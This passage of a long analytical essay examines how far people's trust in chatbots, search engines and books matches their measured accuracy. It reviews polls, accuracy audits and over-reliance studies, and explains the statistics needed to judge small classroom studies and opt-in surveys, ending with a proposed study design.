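Only Brown asked the same people about both chatbots and search engines as tools, and she had ten participants. None of the large experiments asked, as pollsters do, how much people trust chatbots in general compared with search engines. So they can't show whether a good or bad answer changes the opinion that polls measure. If someone learned that ChatAI was wrong about a drug dose, a poll would detect the effect only if they concluded that all chatbots are poor, and not just that ChatAI is poor or that chatbots are bad for questions about drug doses.

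Some newer experiments also measure general trust in AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) had people answer questions with a chatbot's help and recorded how often they chose its answer. It separately measured trust in chatbots for information search, using four statements, and treated that trust as a fixed trait. But people rated their trust after the task, when some had already seen the chatbot make mistakes, so the task may have changed their ratings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) has a better design for measuring changes in trust. Participants rated their general trust in AI, then some of them, chosen at random, read a warning before a chatbot tried to change their views, and all of them rated their trust again. The same design would work with a factual question instead of persuasion.

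### Whether the effects last

Li and Aral's participants spent an average of 13 minutes 40 seconds on the experiment, and Warren's spent six and a half minutes. Greussing's participants read a single chat. None of the three teams questioned their participants again days or weeks later.

In Li and Aral's experiment, people who had links spent more time than the other groups on the first three answers, and then the difference shrank. If the extra attention wears off within a quarter of an hour, some other effects of layout may fade too, though the researchers didn't show whether the extra trust also faded.

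A drop in trust after a mistake should fade if the chatbot is usually right and the user can tell. Suppose someone thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. A poor chatbot is eight times as likely to give a wrong answer (40% against 5%), so one mistake changes the odds that the chatbot is good from even to 1 to 8. Each right answer then multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so five right answers in a row bring them back above even. A daily user could see that many within a day or two.

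People often never learn whether an answer was right, so a mistake might lower their trust for months if they discover it and have no effect if they don't. The studies that followed people over time, the panel surveys and the ten-day programming project, found that average trust rose and fell without a steady trend, but they couldn't link the changes to particular mistakes in factual answers. Testing for that link would take a second questionnaire, sent two weeks later to people who had already learned whether their chatbot's answer was right.

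## Does people's ranking match how accurate the sources are?

People's ranking matches the sources' accuracy for some kinds of question but not for others. Polls find that people trust search engines far more than chatbots, yet chatbots did better than search engines in a 2026 test on false news stories. In another 2026 test, search engines answered more yes-or-no questions correctly than language models that couldn't search the web. None of the recent tests includes books.

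### When trust is calibrated

Suppose Maya expects a chatbot to answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. If it does, her trust is calibrated, meaning it matches the chatbot's accuracy. If it gets 75 right, she trusts it too much by 15 points, and if it gets 98 right, she trusts it too little by 8 points.

Suppose a lesson lowers her estimate to 80. Her error shrinks from 15 points to 5 for the chatbot that gets 75 right, but grows from 8 points to 18 for the one that gets 98 right. A survey would show the same fall in trust in both cases, even though her estimate would become more accurate only in the first.

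A correct overall estimate may not help much either. If Maya is 75% sure of every answer and 75 out of 100 are right, her overall estimate is correct, but she can't tell which answers to check. Ravi is 95% sure of 75 answers, 71 of which are right, and 15% sure of the other 25, 4 of which are right. His overall estimate is also 75%, but he would catch 21 of the 25 mistakes by checking only the 25 answers he doubts.

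### False stories spread by governments

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots, search engines and AI summaries on the same questions. NPR, an American broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines showed.

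NPR checked whether each AI answer began by correcting the false story, accurately analyzed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete fail, and anything in between as muddled. On average, chatbots debunked the stories in about three quarters of answers (roughly 135 of 180).

The comparison with search engines used a looser standard, under which a tool failed only if it did not challenge the story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often.

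The standard is lenient toward both search engines and chatbots. A results page with one good link and nine bad ones passes, even if the reader opens a bad one. Muddled chatbot answers also pass. Meta AI, for example, credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention any doubts until the sixth paragraph.

Google's AI summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the stories, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly did not debunk them. Google objected that such questions are rare and unlike normal use. This is a fair point about everyday searching, because NPR chose subjects on which propagandists had tried to mislead people.

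A NewsGuard audit found a similar figure for chatbots. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. If all the other answers were right, the share of right answers also rose, from 51% to 65%, so it is not obvious whether people should have come to trust chatbots more or less.

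### Yes-or-no questions from search logs

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, tested three search engines, the AI summaries of three search engines, and three language models without web search on 12,165 questions that people had typed into a Chinese search engine. More than half of the questions were about health. For the search engines, they assumed that a reader goes down the results and accepts the first page with a clear yes or no answer.

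| Source | No clear answer | Right when the answer was clear | Right out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 5–17% | 74–75% | 62–72% |
| AI summaries | 18–24% | 74% | 56–61% |
| Language models without web search | 24–57% | 73–79% | 34–55% |

All the sources were about equally accurate when they gave a clear answer, and search engines came out ahead because they gave clear answers more often. Someone who wants an answer every time would rank search engines first, as the public does, but someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might not see much difference.

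None of the sources did much better than always answering "yes," which would have been right for 69% of the questions. When the right answer was "no," search engines were correct in only 32–45% of the cases where they gave a clear answer. The AI summaries and language models did better on those questions, though still not well. The right response to NPR's false stories was also to deny them, which may partly explain why chatbots beat search engines there.

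These results probably understate what current chatbots can do, because most can now search the web. Liu and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1, one of the models they tested, to help decide which answers were right, although people checked samples of its decisions.

### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of chatbots' news answers. For its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. The test followed a first round that the BBC published in February 2025.

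The journalists found significant problems in 45% of the answers, but not all of these were factual errors. According to Library Learning Space, 31% of the answers had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% figure is the better guide to how often chatbots get the news wrong. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sources. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they may have judged strictly. They also didn't test search engines.

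Newer models did much better on narrower questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six models over two weeks in February 2026. Each question was about a detail in that day's BBC reporting in one of six languages. Four models, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, got more than 90% right. GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%.

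This test and the EBU's differ in what they judged as well as in the age of the models. A multiple-choice question covers a single fact, while the EBU's journalists judged whole answers, and a chatbot can name the right city but credit the wrong newspaper. The multiple-choice format also helped the models, whose scores fell by 16–17% on average when they had to answer in their own words. When Suzgun and colleagues added a small false detail to the question, models that had scored 88–96% scored only 19–70%. People who half remember a news story will often ask questions with errors like that.

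ChatGPT was the most trusted chatbot in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, but the two OpenAI models scored lowest in this test. People's ranking of chatbots may thus be as weakly related to accuracy as their ranking of chatbots against search engines.

### What models remember, and what summaries cite

OpenAI's position reversed in a test of factual recall later in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* scores models from −100 to 100, subtracting points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The best score was once 4.8, so models have improved quickly. Out of 100 questions, a score of 44 could mean 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, or 60 right, 16 wrong and 24 refusals, so two chatbots with the same score could differ considerably in how often they give wrong answers.

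Even a single model's accuracy depends on the task. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, Gemini 3 Pro scored 84% on questions that needed a web search, 76% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 46% on questions about images. We can't predict accuracy on one kind of question, subject or country from accuracy on another. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions about civic matters every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated rules as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

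In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI summaries supported the text. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and broke the summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims, usually because the pages didn't mention the claim at all. An unsupported claim can still be true, so 11% is not an error rate, but a reader who checked the links would often fail to find part of the answer.

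A chatbot's users don't necessarily get the accuracy it shows on tests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them a chatbot or a source of their own choice. The people with chatbots did no better than the others. The models are now old, but people will still leave out symptoms when they describe an illness to a newer one.

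### Why books are missing

We have no accuracy figure for books to compare with people's trust in them. A chatbot or search engine will respond to any question, but a researcher testing books would first have to choose which book to open. No book covers yesterday's news, and a good atlas might answer every question about mountains correctly but have nothing on other subjects. Some tests also use edited text as the answer key. Suzgun and colleagues, for example, counted a model as right when it agreed with a BBC article. This approach may be sensible, but it assumes that edited writing is accurate, so the test can't measure that accuracy.

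### How accurate people think chatbots are

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the US a language model's answers with explanations and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. People tended to overestimate it. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers had the models word their answers to match the models' confidence, people's estimates improved and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

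People may not overestimate the models' accuracy this much in daily life, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is right 85% of the time would overestimate its accuracy on these questions even if they judged it well in daily life. The effect of longer explanations doesn't have this problem, because lengthening them didn't change how accurate the answers were.

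People also find it hard to guess which questions a chatbot will get wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants saw how a person or a model had answered one question, then predicted whether the same person or model would answer another correctly. Their predictions were more accurate for people than for models. A colleague who knows the date of a treaty probably also knows who signed it, but the same guess is less reliable with a chatbot.

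Few people seem aware of how hard it is to judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 95% of regular chatbot users were at least somewhat confident that they could do so, but the people in their experiment rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones. Confident wording makes accuracy even harder to judge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of the answers GPT-4o worded confidently were wrong.

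Learning about a mistake sharply lowers people's ratings of a chatbot, but they may keep following its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a consistently unhelpful assistant persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. Their reliance fell to about chance only when they were very confident in their answer and had learned that the assistant kept getting things wrong. An assistant that was sometimes wrong persuaded people more often than a person who gave good advice.

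### Who trusts too much, and who too little

The evidence that people trust generative AI too much is strongest when they judge individual answers on subjects they don't know well, particularly if the answer is long or sounds confident. Most of this evidence comes from studies of older models, which made more mistakes. People may well keep believing fluent answers from newer models, but this will do less harm if those models are right more often.

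Some people trust chatbots too little. In *The Decision to Verify*, people with less trust in chatbots were more likely to end up with the wrong answer when the chatbot was right. The Estonian students who read a longer warning about ChatGPT also rejected more of its correct solutions. And Americans who trust search engines but not AI assistants probably see too large a difference between the two, at least for recent news, where chatbots with web access have done well.

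We can't say whether people who avoid chatbots trust them too little overall, because pollsters offer answers such as "not too much" instead of asking how often people think chatbots are right. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. In its survey, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and people who were very familiar with it had 2.64 times the odds of unfamiliar people of saying it makes them often. For example, if 20% of unfamiliar people said so, about 40% of very familiar people would. But "often" could mean one answer in three or one in twenty, so we can't tell which group is closer to the truth.

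The same goes for school pupils, and for everyone's trust in books. A pollster could settle much of this by showing a representative sample of people 20 questions, asking them to guess how many a chatbot, a search engine and a named reference book would each get right, and then looking up the answers in all three.

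## What can studies of this size and design show?

A study of three students can't show whether a video changes minds. A class of about 50 can reveal a large shift if the same students answer before and after. Polls of thousands can establish a wide gap in trust between search engines and chatbots, but they can't reliably detect a change of a few points if they survey different people each year.

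### How little three unchanged answers rule out

None of the three George Mason students changed their mind about factual sources after the video. Even if the video would change the minds of half of all such students, three picked at random would all keep their views one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so this result doesn't rule out an effect that large.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of shares that are reasonably compatible with a result. Lamberti and colleagues use the exact version that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, though only for the participation rate and not for the students' answers. If x people out of n change their minds, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the solutions of two equations:

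Σ (k = x to n) C(n, k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(n − k) = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(n − k) = 0.025

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. L is the share at which a result of x or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and U is the share at which a result of x or lower would occur 2.5% of the time.

When nobody changes their mind, L is zero and the second equation becomes (1 − U)^n = 0.025, so U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For three students, U is 1 − 0.292, or about 71%, so the video might change anywhere from none to about seven in ten students' minds. The students' ranking of books is also uncertain. If two of the three chose books as the most reliable source, the interval for the share of all such students who would do so runs from 9% to 99%.

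If ten students had taken part and all had kept their opinion, the upper end would have been 31%. With 40 it would have been 9%, and getting below 5% would have taken 72. The two sections had 68 students in total, so even if all of them had taken part and kept their opinion, the upper end would have been 5.3%.

At the pilot's participation rate of 3 in 68, a researcher would need about 1,630 enrolled students to get 72 volunteers. Lamberti and colleagues calculate an interval of 0.9% to 12.4% for that rate, so the number needed could be from about 580 to 8,000. At the 28% rate of their earlier pilot, about 260 would be enough.

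The formula also assumes that the students who answer are a random sample, and volunteers aren't. Nobody knows what the other 65 students thought, so the true figure for the class could be anywhere from zero, if none of them would have changed their minds, to 96%, if all of them would have.

### Counting only the people who switched

When the same people answer a yes-or-no question twice, the usual test is McNemar's. It uses only the people who changed their answers and checks whether they switched mostly in one direction. If the lesson had no effect, a switch in either direction is equally likely.

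With n switchers, of whom m went in the less common direction, the exact test gives

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2^n

with a maximum of 1. This p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if only coin tosses were at work. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 5%.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a transplant. Seven children developed overreactive airways, one stopped having them, and 13 stayed the same. With seven changes in one direction and one in the other, p is 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or 0.070. The children who stayed the same don't affect p, so it would still be 0.070 if there had been 1,300 of them.

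The smallest p-value a study can reach therefore depends on how many people switch. The table shows this p-value when everyone who switches does so in the same direction. The last column gives the mid-p value, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Fagerland and colleagues recommend it because the exact test is too cautious and misses real changes.

| People who switched, all the same way | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
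|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

To reach significance at the 0.05 level, the exact test needs at least six students to change their answers and the mid-p test needs at least five, so a study of three students cannot reach it with either test. Even if the George Mason video had turned all three from distrust to trust, the lowest possible p-value would have been 0.125, from the mid-p test. On the question about dead artists, one student changed answers, which gives an exact p-value of 1.

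In a real class, some students change their answers in each direction, which raises the number of students needed. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how many pairs of answers give an 80% chance of detecting a change, averaged over several scenarios. For a change of 25 percentage points, the exact test needs 49 pairs and the mid-p test 43. For a change of 15 points, they need 113 and 104. The researchers warn against using these averages to plan a study, but they give a rough sense of scale. A study of a class like the one at Virginia Tech could detect a 25-point change if most of the students answered twice, but would probably miss a 15-point one.

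### Twelve missing students at Virginia Tech

O'Brien and colleagues couldn't use McNemar's test because their surveys were anonymous, so they couldn't match each student's two answers. They instead used a test for two separate groups, which tends to be less sensitive here because it doesn't account for mostly the same students answering both times.

The bigger problem is that about 12 students' answers are missing from the second survey's results. Of the 53 students who answered the first survey, 52 answered every rating question, while the published percentages for the second are consistent with 40 respondents. Before the lesson, 28 of 52 students (54%) agreed that chatbots solve problems better than the average physics student. Afterwards, 13 of 40 (32%) did.

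If all 12 missing students still agreed, the true figure after the lesson was 25 of 52, or 48%. A fall from 54% to 48% is a change of three students. If none of the 12 agreed, it was 25%. The same calculation works for the other statements, assuming the 40 students were all among the original 52.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after | Possible range if all 52 had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
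| Chatbots are better at solving problems than the average physics student | 54% | 32% | 25–48% |
| Help from a chatbot can leave me with false confidence | 58% | 88% | 67–90% |
| Chatbots can accurately check my work for mistakes | 54% | 48% | 37–60% |
| Chatbots can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy | 79% | 82% | 63–87% |

The first two changes keep their direction even in the worst case, though they may be much smaller than they look. The last two could have been increases or decreases. Agreement about introductory problems, the study's closest equivalent to a rating of trustworthiness, seemed to hold steady at about 80%, but it could have dropped by 15 points among the whole group.

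These are extremes, and the missing students probably did not all give the same answer. If they had agreed at the same rate as the class did before the lesson, 37% of the 52 would have agreed afterwards that chatbots beat the average student, which would still be a substantial fall.

### Eighteen statements and eight significant changes

O'Brien and colleagues tested 18 statements, and the answers to 8 of them changed at the 5% level. If the two groups of answers had come from identical populations, each test would have had a 5% chance of a false positive, so 18 tests would produce 0.9 false positives on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%.

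Eight false alarms would be extremely unlikely, so the two sets of answers almost certainly differ somewhere. But one of the eight could easily be due to chance, and the 5% test can't show which one.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. For 18 tests, the threshold falls to about 0.0028, and only three statements pass, each with a p-value of 0.002: that chatbots beat the average student, that their help can create false confidence, and that deadlines would be a likely reason for using them. The statement that using chatbots for solutions harms understanding has a p-value of 0.008 and fails. A more lenient method, which limits the expected share of false results among the positive ones to 5%, keeps five of the eight.

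O'Brien and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple tests. They write that their study was a search for patterns and that a correction would have made them more likely to overlook real ones. They add that the answers to different statements are related, so treating them as 18 separate tests would be too strict. This is reasonable for a first study if readers treat the results as hypotheses for someone else to test, as O'Brien and colleagues do. It becomes a problem when a later article quotes results significant at the 5% level as established facts.

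### What else can change between two surveys

Every student at Virginia Tech had the same lesson, and both George Mason sections watched the video, so there was no control group to show how answers would have changed without the lesson or video. Answers may also change because students take an exam between the surveys, read about a chatbot's mistake in the news, or think harder about a question the second time they see it.

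If agreement with a statement falls from 54% to 32% in a class that has the lesson, and from 54% to 46% in a class that only answers the survey twice, the lesson accounts for 14 points of the 22-point drop. In the randomized test of an AI tutorial described earlier, trust fell about as much in the control group as in the tutorial group, which would put the tutorial's effect at about zero.

A study with a control group needs many more students, which helps explain why small pilots often do without one. The difference between two groups' changes is more uncertain than a single group's change, so measuring it as precisely takes twice as many students in each group, or four times as many overall.

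The teacher's views can also shape the answers. At George Mason, the lead researcher taught the course, and the survey was part of an assignment. The anonymous surveys at Virginia Tech removed the fear of a bad grade, but a student who has just spent an hour discussing false confidence may still agree that chatbots cause it because that was plainly the point of the class. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that students may understate how often they use chatbots, even in an anonymous survey.

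Both teams lost data by protecting their students, O'Brien's through anonymity and Lamberti's by asking for consent late so that nobody would feel pressured.

Over longer periods, the tools themselves change. O'Brien and colleagues cite two tests of chatbots on 26 questions about physics graphs. GPT-4 typically got 11 right, and GPT-5 got as many as 24. A student who went from calling chatbots unreliable with graphs to calling them reliable could therefore have had a good reason to change their mind, even without a lesson. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* warns more generally that its survey captures one moment and that opinion may shift as the technology develops.

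Tools also differ between countries at the same time. When Simon and colleagues ran their 2025 survey, Google had not yet launched AI Overviews in France. In the past week, 29% of people there had seen an AI answer to a search, compared with 70% in Argentina. French and Argentine respondents who rated "AI answers" were therefore rating partly different products.

Fractl, a marketing agency, reports a much larger swing. The share of its respondents who said AI was more helpful than traditional search fell from 82% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The 2026 survey had 1,008 American consumers, so sampling error is a poor explanation for a 28-point drop. People may have become disillusioned with AI, search engines may have become more helpful by adding AI summaries, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Asking the same question twice can't separate these explanations unless the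 same people answer it, or at least people recruited in the same way.

### Polls that most people don't answer

Large polls have much smaller random errors than classroom studies, but most people pollsters approach never answer. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points either way. It reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

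A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer think like those who don't. The error in an average is

error = share who don't answer × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

Suppose 3% of the people invited to a poll respond, and 30% of them trust chatbots, compared with 25% of those who don't respond. The poll will overstate trust by 0.97 × 5, or nearly 5 points. This error doesn't depend on sample size, so a poll of 50,000 with the same response rate and the same gap in trust would be just as far off.

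Pew reduces this error by weighting, which gives more influence to people from groups that answer less often. Weighting can't correct for any difference between, say, a 60-year-old graduate who joins a survey panel and one who doesn't. CIVICA's survey of European students also had a response rate of about 3%, but its invitation went to a whole student body, and those most interested in the subject could choose to reply. A random sample has an advantage here because people can refuse to take part but can't volunteer.

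### Opt-in panels

Most of the international figures on trust in AI come from opt-in panels, which usually pay members a little for each survey. YouGov's comparison of search engines with AI assistants and the Reuters Institute's surveys both used such panels. Simon and colleagues say that their method does not allow a conventional margin of error. They also note that online samples miss people who are offline, who tend to be older, poorer and less educated, and that panels attract well-educated, politically active people.

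Opt-in polls are often accurate on simple questions asked of all adults. Courtney Kennedy, who runs survey methods at Pew Research Center, gives presidential approval as an example in a Pew *Q&A*, but says these polls have produced wrong figures for young adults and for rare behavior.

Some respondents to opt-in surveys click through at random to collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included questions designed to catch them in an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Mercer's team had invented. 18% failed at least one of four such questions. Failures were most common among those who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic, probably because many of them had given a false age or ethnicity.

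These respondents also tend to say yes. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. Removing everyone who fell for a trap cut this share to 1%, but other defenses worked less well. When Mercer kept only people whose name and address matched a voter record, the share rose to 12%, because the check had mostly removed genuine people who preferred not to give their details.

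Respondents who say yes to every question distort small percentages most. Suppose one respondent in ten does this. If half of the genuine respondents use chatbots, the poll result will be 55%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 5% of them get news from chatbots, the result will be 14.5%, nearly three times the true figure.

Fraudulent responses can undermine a poll's findings, as happened with a British report on churchgoing. In April 2025 the Bible Society published a report, based on YouGov polling, in which the share of people in England and Wales attending church at least monthly rose from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. The report suggested a revival, particularly among the young. YouGov later found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data, and the society withdrew the report, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. In the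 British Social Attitudes survey, which selects its respondents at random, weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025, with no rise among the young, according to NatCen's *No revival in sight*.

The same company's panels supplied the finding, also reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, that 70% of American online searchers trust search engines and 28% trust AI assistants. But fraud of this kind is unlikely to have created the gap. If a tenth of respondents say yes to both sources, or answer at random for both, they add the same amount to each percentage and shrink the difference. The gap among the genuine respondents would then be 42/0.9, or about 47 points. A 42-point lead for search engines is much safer evidence than a four-point rise in churchgoing or trust.

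Panels also differ in the kind of people they attract. When EMI Research Solutions (2026), a company that supplies survey samples, asked several panels about ChatGPT, 55% of people in one panel and 26% in another had used it in the past 30 days. As noted earlier, 44% of American ChatGPT users and 20% of other people agreed that software that uses AI is trustworthy. At those rates, about 33% of the first panel and 26% of the second would agree. A pollster who switched panels between two years could thus report a seven-point change in trust even if nobody had changed their mind.

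A newer worry is that people will have AI programs fill in the surveys. Kennedy calculates that someone running five fake accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, could hypothetically make $30,000 a month. So far this seems uncommon in at least some places. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study whose answer was "not yet." Two of the researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to an online panel, though an outside researcher called the analysis rigorous and said human fraud is the broader problem.

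### Polls that recruit only AI users

Some pollsters go further and interview only people who already use AI, and so miss those most likely to distrust it.

The marketing firm Eight Oh Two surveyed 500 "AI-savvy" people in November 2025. According to Pulse's *AI Is Changing How We Search Online*, 27% of them trusted friends and family most, 21% (105 people) trusted AI most, and 19% (95 people) trusted search engines most. The margin of error on the difference between AI and search engines is more than five points, so the two-point gap does not reliably reverse the ranking in YouGov's survey. The sample also consisted of AI enthusiasts, not adults in general. If half of all adults answered as they did, and the other half put search engines first 30% of the time and AI 3% of the time, search engines would lead by about 25% to 12%.

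The invitation can have a similar effect without deliberate screening. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a Prolific survey that invited people to answer questions on "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes." The researchers concluded that this title had probably drawn people who knew and liked the subject. They suggest leaving AI out of the invitation and using a probability sample.

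Polls for the marketing trade often over-represent heavy users too. In Orbit Media's *The AI-Search Adoption Survey*, 72% of the 1,110 respondents used AI at least once a day. Pew found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. The two questions aren't identical, but a threefold difference suggests Orbit Media's respondents are far from typical.

A sample skewed toward AI users can still be informative if it favors search engines. Chain Store Age's *Survey* reports a poll of 1,025 American and British Prolific users aged 18 to 64, of whom 81% had used AI search tools in the past three months. Of the respondents, 43.3% trusted traditional search engines more, 20.5% trusted AI more, and 36.2% trusted both equally. Older people and non-users were underrepresented, and including more of them would probably have widened search engines' lead.

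How a pollster defines a user also affects the level of trust measured. Talker Research surveyed 1,000 "active AI users" in April 2026, defined as people who use Google's AI Overviews. Someone who sees the summaries every day but scrolls past them because they look unreliable would probably not count, so high trust in this group is partly a result of the definition.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) recruited 1,999 Americans who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and says the results describe users, not all adults. So Zou weighted the answers to match the estimated population of users. Most pollsters weight their samples to match the whole adult population, but doing this to a sample of users would give extra weight to older users without adding any older people who avoid AI. No weighting can recover the opinions of people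 who were screened out.

Zou reports that 76% of people who used the chatbot Claude ranked it among their three most trusted, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but didn't use it. These figures fit equally well with people choosing the chatbot they already trusted, so they don't establish Zou's conclusion that people come to trust it through use.

### A study that could answer the question

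A better study would test whether a lesson or a short spell of use changes how far students trust a chatbot, compared with a search engine and a book. It would need three groups, with each student assigned by chance:

- Students who have a 45-minute lesson on how chatbots get facts wrong.
- Students who spend 45 minutes looking up facts with a chatbot and then see which answers were right.
- Students who have a 45-minute lesson on something unrelated, such as note-taking.

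The last group would show what happens without any teaching about AI. If a company released a better chatbot halfway through, all three groups would hear about it, so comparing them would still be fair.

Students would read 20 factual questions and estimate how many each source would answer correctly, as suggested in the previous section. The sources should be specific, such as ChatGPT with web search turned on, Google's ordinary results without the AI summary, and a named almanac that the student can open. Every student would judge all three, in random order. An answer such as "14 out of 20" means the same thing before and after a lesson, while the meaning of "somewhat trustworthy" may shift. Comparing the estimates with the sources' real scores would then show whether any change made the estimates more accurate.

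Researchers running studies of this size and design should name one main outcome in advance, the estimate for the chatbot, and treat everything else as exploratory. This avoids the problem of the 18 statements.

**Sample size.** Suppose the researchers want to detect a change of one question out of 20, students' estimates typically vary by four questions, and a student's estimates before and after have a correlation of 0.6. Comparing each of the two AI groups with the control group takes two tests, so each should use a threshold of 2.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of students per group is

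n = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² × 4² × (1 − 0.6²) / 1² ≈ 195

The total is 585 students. The 2.24 comes from the 2.5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The four and the 0.6 are guesses, and a small pilot would be a good way to measure them.

If a third of the students drop out, the study has to start with about 880. That would require inviting about 3,100 students at the 28% participation rate of the earlier George Mason pilot, or about 20,000 at the later pilot's rate. A single course can't supply that many, so several universities would have to cooperate, pay students for their time and ask for consent at the start.

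Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would be easier, but classmates influence each other and share a teacher, so their results tend to be similar. With 30 students per class and a correlation of only 0.02 between classmates, the study would need 58% more students. Giving each student a private link to their own lesson avoids most of this increase, although friends may still compare notes.

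Students would answer a week before the session, at the end of it, and six weeks later. The main result should be the one at six weeks, because by then students will have had time to use chatbots normally and will be less likely to repeat what they think the teacher wants. After a year, more students would have dropped out, and the rest would be judging a different product.

Someone other than the teacher should send the surveys, with an invitation that describes them as being about how people look things up and doesn't mention AI. Students could make up a code, for instance from a house number and the first letters of a parent's name, so that researchers can match their answers across surveys without knowing who they are. Before the final survey, the researchers could offer a small prize for a correct answer to a hard factual question and record which source each student opens first.

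Students don't represent the public, so a polling company would have to ask a probability sample of adults the same 20 questions. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI, used this kind of sample in October 2026, when it worked with the polling firm Ipsos to survey 2,015 US adults from a randomly recruited panel. It labeled the questions that only recent AI users were asked. A survey of trust should ask everyone every question, including people who have never used a chatbot. With 2,000 adults, about half of them AI users, the margin of error would be roughly three points for each group, before any allowance for weighting.
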